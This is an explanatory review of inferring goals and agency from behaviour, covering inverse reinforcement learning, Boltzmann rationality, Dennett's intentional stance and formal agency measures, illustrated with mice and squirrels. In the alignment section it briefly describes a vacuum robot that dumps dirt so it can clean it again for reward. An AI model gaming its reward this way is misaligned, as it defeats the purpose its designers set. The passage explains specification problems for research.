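# Inferring goals and agency from the behaviour of animals and humans

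## What would it mean to learn about agency by watching living things?

Goal inference is the attempt to work out an animal's or a person's goals from their behaviour. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have each tried to develop methods for it, and since the late 1990s some artificial intelligence researchers have hoped to build machines that can do it.

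A mouse in a maze runs up a corridor to a junction. There is a crumb of bread just to the left and a piece of cheese a little further off to the right. On most runs the mouse turns right and eats the cheese. When an experimenter blocks the right-hand passage, the mouse noses at the block for a while and then finds another way round.

Someone watching the mouse could learn three things, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the mouse is an agent, meaning a system whose behaviour is well explained by saying that it pursues something. Ending up in the same place every time is not enough to make something an agent, since a marble on a slope does that too. The second is what the mouse wants, which is probably cheese, though it might be the warmth of that corner of the maze. The third is how to pursue goals oneself, since an observer can see how the mouse gets round an obstacle.

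In practice, it is possible to do one of these without another. A biologist can be sure that an unfamiliar beetle is pursuing a goal without knowing what the goal is. A robot that copied the mouse turn for turn would reach the cheese in this maze without having learned that the cheese was the goal, and would drive into a wall in the next maze. Someone can also know what the mouse wants without wanting it too, as a pest controller does when baiting a trap. The sections below cover the three in order, starting with how to tell an agent from a mechanism, which involves statistical tests.

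### The mouse as a decision problem

Most of the mathematical work is based on one model, the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. A *state* is a description of the situation, such as where the mouse is and what food is left. An *action* is something the agent can do there. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action; "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. A *reward function* gives each state, or each combination of state and action, a number for how much the agent wants it. "Reward" here means that number, not the food itself. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

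The watcher sees only behaviour, not these numbers. The theory describes behaviour with a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy carries no information about motive. For example, "turns right four times in five" fully describes what happens at the junction but doesn't explain why.

To get from wants to behaviour, the model first calculates the long-run value of each action. This value, Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. An ideally rational agent always picks the action with the highest Q. That is a poor model of mice, because a single left turn where it predicts a right turn would refute it. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal policy almost always settles on a single action in each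 state, so a model of a perfect chooser cannot account for different choices in the same situation.

The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely. The formula, which computer scientists call the softmax and economists the multinomial logit, is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{\beta\,Q(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{\beta\,Q(s,a')\}}$$

where π is the policy and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. As β grows it comes closer and closer to always taking the best action.

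Suppose the crumb is worth 2 to the mouse and the cheese 4, and the cheese takes two steps longer to reach. With γ = 0.9, turning right is worth 4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.24 and turning left is worth 2. If β = 1, the mouse turns right on about 78% of runs; if β = 5, it does so on 99.8%. If the mouse is impatient, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, turning right is worth only 1, and the mouse does so on 27% of runs, although it likes cheese as much as before.

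The mouse in the example would also turn right 78% of the time if it wanted everything twice as much and were half as rational, as measured by β. This makes it harder to infer the mouse's desires and rationality from its behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about what the randomness is. In the economists' version, Rawat and Rust explain, the agent makes no errors. It always takes the best option, but its choices look random because the observer cannot see everything that matters to it at that moment. Perhaps the left passage smells interesting on some mornings. Some computer scientists interpret the same randomness as a failure to optimise, while others include a preference for mixed behaviour in the objective itself. The curve fits equally well whether the mouse's left turns are mistakes or sensible choices. (The versions also differ slightly in how Q counts future randomness, but this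 makes no difference in a maze with a single choice.) Rawat and Rust use β for the discount factor, and their 1/σ is the β used here.

Boltzmann rationality is one example of a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and limits. A mouse that goes right out of habit has a different planner, as does one that forgets where the cheese was. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats a learning algorithm as a map from a reward function to behaviour, and *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) as the attempt to invert that map and infer the reward from behaviour. This inference requires some assumption about the planner.

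### Goals and their neighbours

Ordinary speech has several words for what the mouse is after, and they differ in ways that matter later.

A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. A reward function can represent a goal, with a large reward at the cheese and zero elsewhere, but it can also represent trade-offs, such as how much danger the cheese is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises a *preference* as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". A mouse can prefer cheese to bread even while it is asleep and pursuing no goal.

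An *intention* involves more commitment than either. The philosopher Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise what a person does over time. For example, somebody's desire to visit Lisbon has become an intention by the time they have booked the week off and still need to find a flight.

Unlike the others, *biological function* need not belong to the animal's point of view. *Function and Teleology* describes one standard account, on which a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts, for example, exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Antelopes leap stiffly into the air when a predator is near, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* gives as an example of a function claim that this leaping signals to the predator that it has been noticed. The leaping could have this function even if the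 antelope doesn't intend to signal anything.

### How the question arose

People readily see goals, even where there are none. In the classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed groups of undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They made the film by photographing cardboard cut-outs one exposure at a time, moving them slightly between exposures.

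Heider and Simmel told the first group, of 34 students, only to write down what happened in the picture. Thirty-three described the shapes as living things, two of them as birds and the rest mostly as people. Nineteen told a connected story. The one student who described the film in geometric terms still called the large triangle "he" near the end. They told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 used words like "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle; half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman. They then showed the film backwards to a third group of 44. All but two still saw human actions, though their stories agreed with one another much less.

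The cardboard shapes had no goals. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the motion gave viewers the impression of purpose, not whether the viewers were right. Their experiment is therefore evidence about observers, and it shows that a strong impression of purpose proves little about the thing being watched. Describing motion in human terms still has some use, because words like "chasing" and "hiding" summarise a lot of movement briefly. Heider and Simmel used a few human terms to describe their own film because a purely geometrical description "would be too complicated and too difficult to understand".

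Infants first show signs of telling animate from inanimate motion at around six months, according to *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022). The paper reviews research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. It also describes an experiment in which an adult who was busy writing didn't notice a marker fall off the table and then looked for it. Infants of 12 to 18 months inferred what the adult was looking for and pointed to the marker or fetched it.

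Economists approached the problem from the opposite direction because they were suspicious of mental states. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to feelings, in what later became revealed preference theory. A shopper who takes apples when pears are on offer has revealed a preference for apples, and to be consistent must take pears only when apples are unavailable. The proposal was very influential, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never fully adopted it, and the view that preferences are in the mind now seems to dominate. One reason to hesitate over Samuelson's definition is that the patient mouse and the impatient mouse choose differently while liking cheese equally, which an observer who equates liking with choosing cannot express.

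Philosophy's best-known contribution is the *intentional stance*. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of nature to its parts. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as built, as a typist expects a bell to ring near the margin. Someone taking the intentional stance credits it with information and goals and asks what would be rational for it to do. Dennett also uses the example of a mouse, with a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict that the mouse will go to the cheese without studying its nerves or its training.

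Dennett treats adopting the stance as a practical decision, justified by how well it predicts, and thinks we shouldn't worry about whether the mouse *really* has beliefs and desires. In *Precis of the intentional stance*, Dennett (1988) applied the term "intentional system" to anything whose performance the stance predicts and explains, "whatever its innards". The definition of an agent given above, with its "well explained by", comes from this idea and has the same difficulty, that somebody has to decide how well is well enough.

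The 1971 paper also gives a reason to start with living things. The stance should be useful where there is reason to suppose that a system is well designed for its circumstances, and natural selection supplies such a reason even for creatures on another planet. Dennett acknowledged that the method is circular, since an observer infers desires from behaviour by assuming beliefs, and vice versa. The observer anchors these inferences in what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that evolution has designed it reasonably well.

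In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this as the technical problem of finding an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Part of the motive was scientific, since the reward functions of animals and people can't be observed directly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, his 2000 paper with Andrew Ng, proposed using the approach to learn a skill from an expert and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

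Econometricians had been working on this problem for longer. Daniel McFadden worked out the statistics of one-off choices in 1973, and in 1987 John Rust extended them to sequences of choices in which each affects the next. Control engineers had their own version, which dates to Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964. Rust's later survey with Pranjal Rawat shows that one leading form of IRL is mathematically almost the same as the standard econometric model, though the two fields developed separately and with different aims. Economists mostly want to predict how people will behave under rules that nobody has tried. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little change, that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and simulated other taxes.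 They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. The forecast is only as good as the estimated preferences.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want, and one obstacle is that people are bad at writing down what they want. A textbook example from Russell and Peter Norvig is a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. It earns the most by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, over and over. Writing a rule that excludes this behaviour takes some thought, and excluding the next such trick takes more. If a machine could infer what people care about by watching them, people would not have to write these rules.

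This has worked at a large scale in at least one narrow setting. A Google Maps project that Rawat and Rust describe fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to learn how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its route recommendations improved by 16 to 24% on a measure of overall route quality. Choosing a route is an easy case, though, since the options are known and people reveal their preferences just by travelling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* objects that behaviour is often a clumsy way to communicate. Somebody who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so in one sentence, but would have to get up and make it for several days for a machine to learn this by watching.

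Animals such as mice are useful here partly because an observer has to learn everything about their goals from outside their heads. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* calls animals the only known examples of successful autonomous agents. "Only" is now too strong, because AI agents have since carried out long tasks on their own. But animals are still the agents that people have studied longest, from roundworms following chemical gradients to mice raiding a pantry. They pursue several competing aims over long stretches of time, which makes their goals hard to infer from any single run through a maze.

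## How can an observer tell an agent from a mechanism?

On Dennett's view, the mouse is an agent and the marble isn't, because attributing wants helps us predict only the mouse's behaviour. Since 2018, researchers have tried to calculate how much it helps, instead of judging by eye.

### Comparing two descriptions

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the fact that an observer can describe any system in two ways. A *device* description gives a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, switch on the heating". An *agent* description gives a goal, such as "keep the room close to the setting", and the observer must work out what a system with that goal would do.

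They borrow three examples from Dennett. A falling stone follows a parabola. An observer who thinks the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes that curve, while Newton's laws predict the curve directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because it is about equally simple to describe as an agent or as a device. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use a neural network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network picks a move from the current position without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter. On this view, a system can be an agent without planning.

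To make the comparison exact, the observer lists possible devices, gives each one a prior weight, and averages the probabilities that they assign to the observed behaviour. Call the result M_d. The observer then does the same for a list of goals. For each goal, the observer works out the best actions and assumes that the agent takes one of them most of the time and makes a mistake otherwise. Averaging over goals and error rates gives M_g. If agent and device were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

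$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended on the square in front and its last move, which allows more than 10^14 rules. Agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The researchers steered the triangle along various paths and calculated how surprising each path would be from a device and from an agent. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a lower value means a better fit, and each extra point divides the probability by about 2.7.

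| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changed goal midway (agents keep one goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
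| Changed goal midway (agents may switch) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The straight run makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The results mostly match intuition, but some depend on what the observer put on the lists. The wall-follower might have wanted to stay near walls, but that wasn't one of the four goals. The triangle that changed its mind is a device or an agent depending on whether the observer thinks agents can change their minds. For the random path, guessing among four directions would have had a surprise of 138.6, lower than under either description. But the calculation has no option for "neither" and gives a 92% probability of a device.

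In theory, the distinction between agents and devices also nearly disappears if the list of devices contains every possible computer program and the observer has unlimited computing power. One of those programs takes a goal as input and works out the best actions, so describing an agent as a device adds only the length of that program to the description, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest restoring the distinction by penalising slow programs. But this can penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent, so they propose a handicap for agents to compensate. Nothing in the behaviour determines how big the handicap should be. They accept this, and call their definition of agency relative.

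### Changing the world to see what happens

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper argues against relying on what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. An observer might mistake the rock for something that is trying to stop the water, but it wouldn't grow if somebody widened the pipe.

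(The rock isn't the best example against Orseau and colleagues, since "stays where it is" is a very short device description. The criticism works better for complicated behaviour that happens to suit some purpose. Kenton and colleagues also point out that when a system has only two possible behaviours, both descriptions are already so short that comparing them says little.)

Their main example is a mouse on ice. It stands in the middle of three squares and steps left or right. It lands where it meant to with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and stepping left gets it 30% of the time.

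An observer sees the mouse step right every day. It may want the cheese, like the right-hand side, or have a stiff left leg. Another month of watching won't help, because all three explanations predict more steps to the right, but an intervention will. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should start stepping left. If the experimenter instead changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, it should also step left, to slide right. A mouse with a stiff left leg would keep stepping right in both cases.

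Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal graph, in which arrows show what directly affects what. The mouse's step affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. They then add a second layer, which gives each variable a *mechanism* that sets how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism is p for position, q for getting cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for the step. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and draws an arrow wherever another mechanism changes in response. Purely physical mechanisms usually don't respond to one another. For example, the law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in a flat country and a mountainous one. The mouse's decision rule, however, responds to both the ice and the cheese.

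Two more interventions separate the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. In the first, the experimenter gives out cheese regardless of the mouse's position. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. In the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's step have no effect on its position. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the cheese's location, it made its earlier adjustments for their consequences.

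Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals, given five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents respond optimally to every intervention. A real mouse has to discover that the ice has changed, so the experimenter must repeat each condition until the mouse has finished learning. If the mouse never adjusts, it might have no goal or might not have noticed the change.

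Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to policies that a computer learned in training and that no longer change. By the same reasoning, it seems that a reflex an animal can't modify would not make the animal an agent, although natural selection would have produced a different reflex in a different world.

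The result also depends on which variables the experimenter records. If the graph includes the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the procedure identifies the position as the goal. The procedure also merges agents that share a goal. In an example with a human and a robot, it assigns all the decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is wrong.

### Measuring how much a goal helps

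*Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure instead. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is how much better an observer predicts a system's behaviour by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. They adapted it from maximum entropy IRL.

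This time the mouse is in the middle of a maze and can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right, which are equally likely. The observer proposes a goal, such as a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse with that goal could be anything from hopeless to perfect at pursuing it, so the observer considers a Boltzmann-rational policy for every value of β and keeps the one that best predicts the mouse. For a single choice between n actions, the score is

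$$\text{MEG}=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where the average is over what the mouse really does. When there are several choices in a row, their contributions add up.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model assigns that move the same probability, which requires β = ln 2. The average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing between two directions gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the best model predicts it perfectly, with a log-probability of 0, and the score is 0.69, the maximum for two directions. If the mouse picks a direction at random, no model does better than guessing and the score is 0.

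A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, and a model with an extremely negative β always takes the worst action, so it predicts this mouse perfectly. They explain that the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's record with the cheese is to be an accident. Missing it a hundred times out of a hundred is as unlikely by chance as getting it a hundred times. They suggest that anyone who finds this strange can put a minus sign on the score of a policy that does worse than chance. An observer who plans to use cheese as bait should do so, because the unsigned score doesn't show whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

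Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the MEG score, so the observer doesn't have to separate how strongly the mouse wants something from how rational it is.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated grid, where an agent must get from one corner to another without going over a cliff, and wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the agent's behaviour more random, its score fell towards zero. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy for each version. The score for the true goal fell, because many policies succeed when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But when they searched by computer for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high. This was because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares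 predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

An observer also has to define goals over outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, rather than over its movements. Otherwise, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, as if the mouse turned right because it wanted to turn right. The calculation requires trying out other policies in the same environment. That is easy in a simulation, but someone watching wild mice would need a good model of their surroundings.

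### Untidy mazes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to MEG by imagining the maze without cheese. All routes are then equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random can't be distinguished from one that pursues cheese as well as possible. They take this to show that the definition is too permissive, though they concede in a footnote that MEG is 0 in this case. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the score is always 0 for a goal that the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every behaviour is then equally optimal. This objection doesn't seem very damaging, because a maze without cheese offers no evidence about which mice would go for cheese. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty maze is a harder case for MEG, because most people would say that it is looking for food, but it also scores 0 for the goal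 of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues do warn that a low score can mean a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals.

The objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece. It might want to eat now, to have the cheese for later, or just to stop being hungry. In the simple maze all of these goals predict the same movements, so they all get the same score. An experimenter can separate some of them, for example by feeding the mouse beforehand, a form of what psychologists call outcome devaluation. But each experiment settles only one detail, and there are always more. The grid with the enlarged goal has the same problem, since the goal that best predicted the agent was narrower than its real one.

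Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Both mice can smell the cheese and watch each other, and only one can get there first. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move now depends on the other's, which puts a loop into a causal graph that should have none. Game theorists have methods for this, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the observer has to assume something about how the mice reason about each other. This is a serious practical limit, because most animals live among other animals, but there could still be a fact about what each mouse wants.

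### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only describes how well a model fits a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general argument. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these conditions requires a choice by the observer.

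To judge whether a system is an agent, an observer has to make several choices, and Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. One is where to draw the system's boundary, which for a person holding a stick could include the stick or not. Another is which variables to include, and whether the system is the source of an action depends on this, as Kenton and colleagues also found. The observer also needs a principle for deciding what counts as a goal, because behaviour alone doesn't rule out saying that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° wants the room to be at 20°, or that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. Finally, the observer has to decide what counts as adapting, since a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive in one sense and unchanging in another.

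This would probably not have troubled Dennett, who wrote that the matter is "settled pragmatically" (quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, 2011). Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to treating goals as useful heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions. Their position is therefore closer to Dennett's than the title of their paper suggests.

Usefulness is also partly objective. Two observers who agree on the maze, the candidate goal and the family of models will both calculate 0.19 for the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, compares the centre of gravity with the "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock Dennett has ever lost. Both are abstract points with exact locations, but Dennett argues that centres of gravity deserve to count as real because they are useful in science. McAllister,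 in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, similarly treats a pattern as an objective feature of the data that becomes significant only when somebody picks it out.

This reply works only if observers can agree on a frame or convert between frames. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have formulas for converting it. Abel and colleagues have no such formulas, and do not yet have a mathematical definition of a frame. They suggest choosing frames by how well they predict, in the spirit of Dennett, but an observer also has to decide what to predict. While the cheese stays on the right, "wants cheese" and "has a stiff left leg" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well. They make different predictions only when the experimenter moves the cheese. An observer who wants to predict what the mouse will do in a new situation therefore needs a description that has kept predicting correctly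 after such interventions.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter rule, which allows talk of goals only where it unifies behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different senses, and a physiologist would probably find nothing common to those behaviours that is absent from the rest of what it does. Describing them all as looking for food therefore adds something to the physiological account. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so Bennett's rule clearly excludes it.

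### Looking inside

Other researchers think that no amount of outward behaviour is enough to identify an agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. They also argue that an observer who relies on behaviour alone can't tell an agent from a good imitation. Their example is the best poker player at the table, who has the capacity to win but can lose because of bad cards. This is a good argument against judging from one evening's play, but an experimenter could deal the player different hands without examining the player's internal workings. Kenton and colleagues recommend this kind of intervention.

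Kagan and colleagues sort systems by how they process information. The simplest have no memory and react to each input in a fixed way. More complex ones have a memory, but the rule for using it never changes. In the most complex, the system's own activity changes the rule. They propose that only systems in this last class can be agents, but don't claim that all of them are. One of their examples is an electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity, which would be hard to call an agent. The sorting also depends partly on the observer's choices. They put on/off thermostats in the lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the middle one, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control.

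Three papers from 2026 look for agency in a system's organisation. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) criticises accounts like Dennett's for leaving out what starts an action and for giving results that vary with the observer. It locates the start of an action in one part of the system intervening on another, because if something outside the system always had to set it going, the explanation would never reach a beginning.

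*A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes goal-directedness from agency. On its account, a living thing is goal-directed if it tends to keep itself in a state in which it can survive. To be an agent, it must also anticipate, and change how it interacts with its surroundings based on its internal processes. Sweating in the heat would be goal-directed, and moving into the shade before the day gets hot might show agency. An observer who saw only that an animal's temperature stayed steady couldn't tell which it was doing.

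*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies Lenia, a computer simulation in which lifelike patterns move around and recover from damage. The paper discusses a proposal by Heylighen (2023) that a system is goal-directed if it returns to the same state after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl does this too, so Heylighen excludes it by requiring goal-directed systems to be far from equilibrium, which roughly means that they need a constant supply of energy. But this requirement also excludes the patterns in Lenia, which have no obvious equivalent of energy. The paper raises the possibility of measuring goal-directedness from the way a system moves when something disturbs it, but leaves open whether this would work.

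A real system's goal can be hard to identify even by looking inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that very different settings can serve the same goal. Their networks only sorted data points, so the experiment is limited evidence about systems that act over time. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found brain activity that tracked the animals' progress through a task. If mice work like this in general, someone who searches a mouse's brain for a representation of cheese may be looking for the wrong thing.

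Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success by combining both kinds of evidence. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door, it picked up the key on only 17% of runs. Kenton and colleagues look for this sort of adjustment, but here it was imperfect, because 75% of the model's wrong moves in the grids without a door were towards the useless key.

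They then trained a separate program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model represented itself, the goal and the walls. The reconstructed maps were blurry but put the model and its goal within about two squares of their true positions on average. An average of 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An observer who saw only the behaviour would have counted those moves as evidence against a goal, although the model may have been heading for the goal's position on its internal map. Some of the agreement must be luck, because there are only four directions and often two are equally good. The model's moves also did not change when Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer at the points where they had read the maps, so the maps may contain information about the grid that the model does not use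 to choose its moves.

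## How is a reward function recovered from behaviour?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer has to find the goal, whereas the tests for agency mostly score a goal that the observer has already thought of. The search is usually by trial and error. The observer guesses a reward function, works out how an agent with that reward would behave, compares this with what the animal did, adjusts the guess, and repeats.

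Suppose a squirrel visits a clearing 100 times, feeding under a hazel on 88 visits and under an oak on 12. The observer first guesses that the two patches are worth the same. If the squirrel is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it should then choose the hazel on half its visits. That is too few, so the observer raises the hazel's reward. If the hazel is worth 3 more than the oak, the predicted share is 95%, which is too high. A difference of about 2 gives the observed 88%.

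Much of the history of IRL is about what to do with visits like those 12 to the oak.

### Margins

The first method, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that the agent always takes the best action. If the observer knows what the agent does in every state, this assumption becomes a list of inequalities, because the observed action must lead to at least as much future reward as any alternative. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write them as

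$$(P_{a^*}-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}\,r\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every other action }a$$

where r lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the transition probabilities for action a, and a* is the observed action. The middle term adds up the discounted rewards from following the observed policy for ever. The right-hand side is zero because the observed action only has to be as good as the others.

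Many rewards satisfy these inequalities, including one that is the same everywhere, since it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that makes the observed actions better than the next-best ones by the largest total margin, with a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Zhu and colleagues tried it on a simulated 16 × 16 grid and solved it in 1.65 seconds. The best policy for the inferred reward matched the true one on 94% of squares.

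The squirrel is a problem for this method. If the squirrel never makes a mistake and sometimes goes to each patch, the patches must be equally good, and the difference between 88 and 12 has no effect on the inferred reward. Zhu and colleagues warn that strongly inconsistent behaviour tends to produce a reward of zero everywhere. They suggest dividing the record into stretches, each with its own subgoal, and inferring a reward for each stretch. This suits an animal that drinks and then forages, but the observer has to know where to divide the record.

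### Matching what the agent does

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a machine to learn skills, such as driving, from demonstrations. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. The expected total reward of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where w holds the weights and μ(π) holds the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals are close to the expert's, it will get nearly as much reward as the expert whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to find the right weights.

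Their algorithm starts with a random policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and tries it next. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a margin above some small tolerance. Some mixture of the policies tried then has almost the same feature totals as the expert.

One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm produced driving that looked similar to the demonstration in all five. The reward weights it found were a less reliable guide to what the driver wanted. In one style the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, but the weights behind the learned policy put a small positive value on collisions. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm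 may not recover the true reward.

Feature matching can also produce odd predictions for inconsistent behaviour. It can yield a mixed policy, in which one policy is chosen at random at the start and followed throughout. For the squirrel's whole record, this could mean an 88% chance of always visiting the hazel and a 12% chance of always visiting the oak. The average is right, but the real squirrel visits both trees.

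### Putting probabilities on rewards

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, allows the agent to be inconsistent. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function and multiplies it by the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with that reward would have made the observed choices. As Rawat and Rust explain, a computer then explores the possible rewards by proposing random changes to the current one. It works out the behaviour that each new reward would produce, and is more likely to keep the change if the new reward is more probable than the old one.

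The answer is a range of plausible reward differences. With β = 1 and a flat prior, there is a 95% probability that the hazel is worth between about 1.4 and 2.7 more than the oak. If the squirrel had chosen the hazel on all 100 visits, a larger difference would always have fit the choices better, and only the prior could have kept the estimate finite.

Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's earlier margin method finds the single most probable reward function under an implicit prior that most rewards are near zero.

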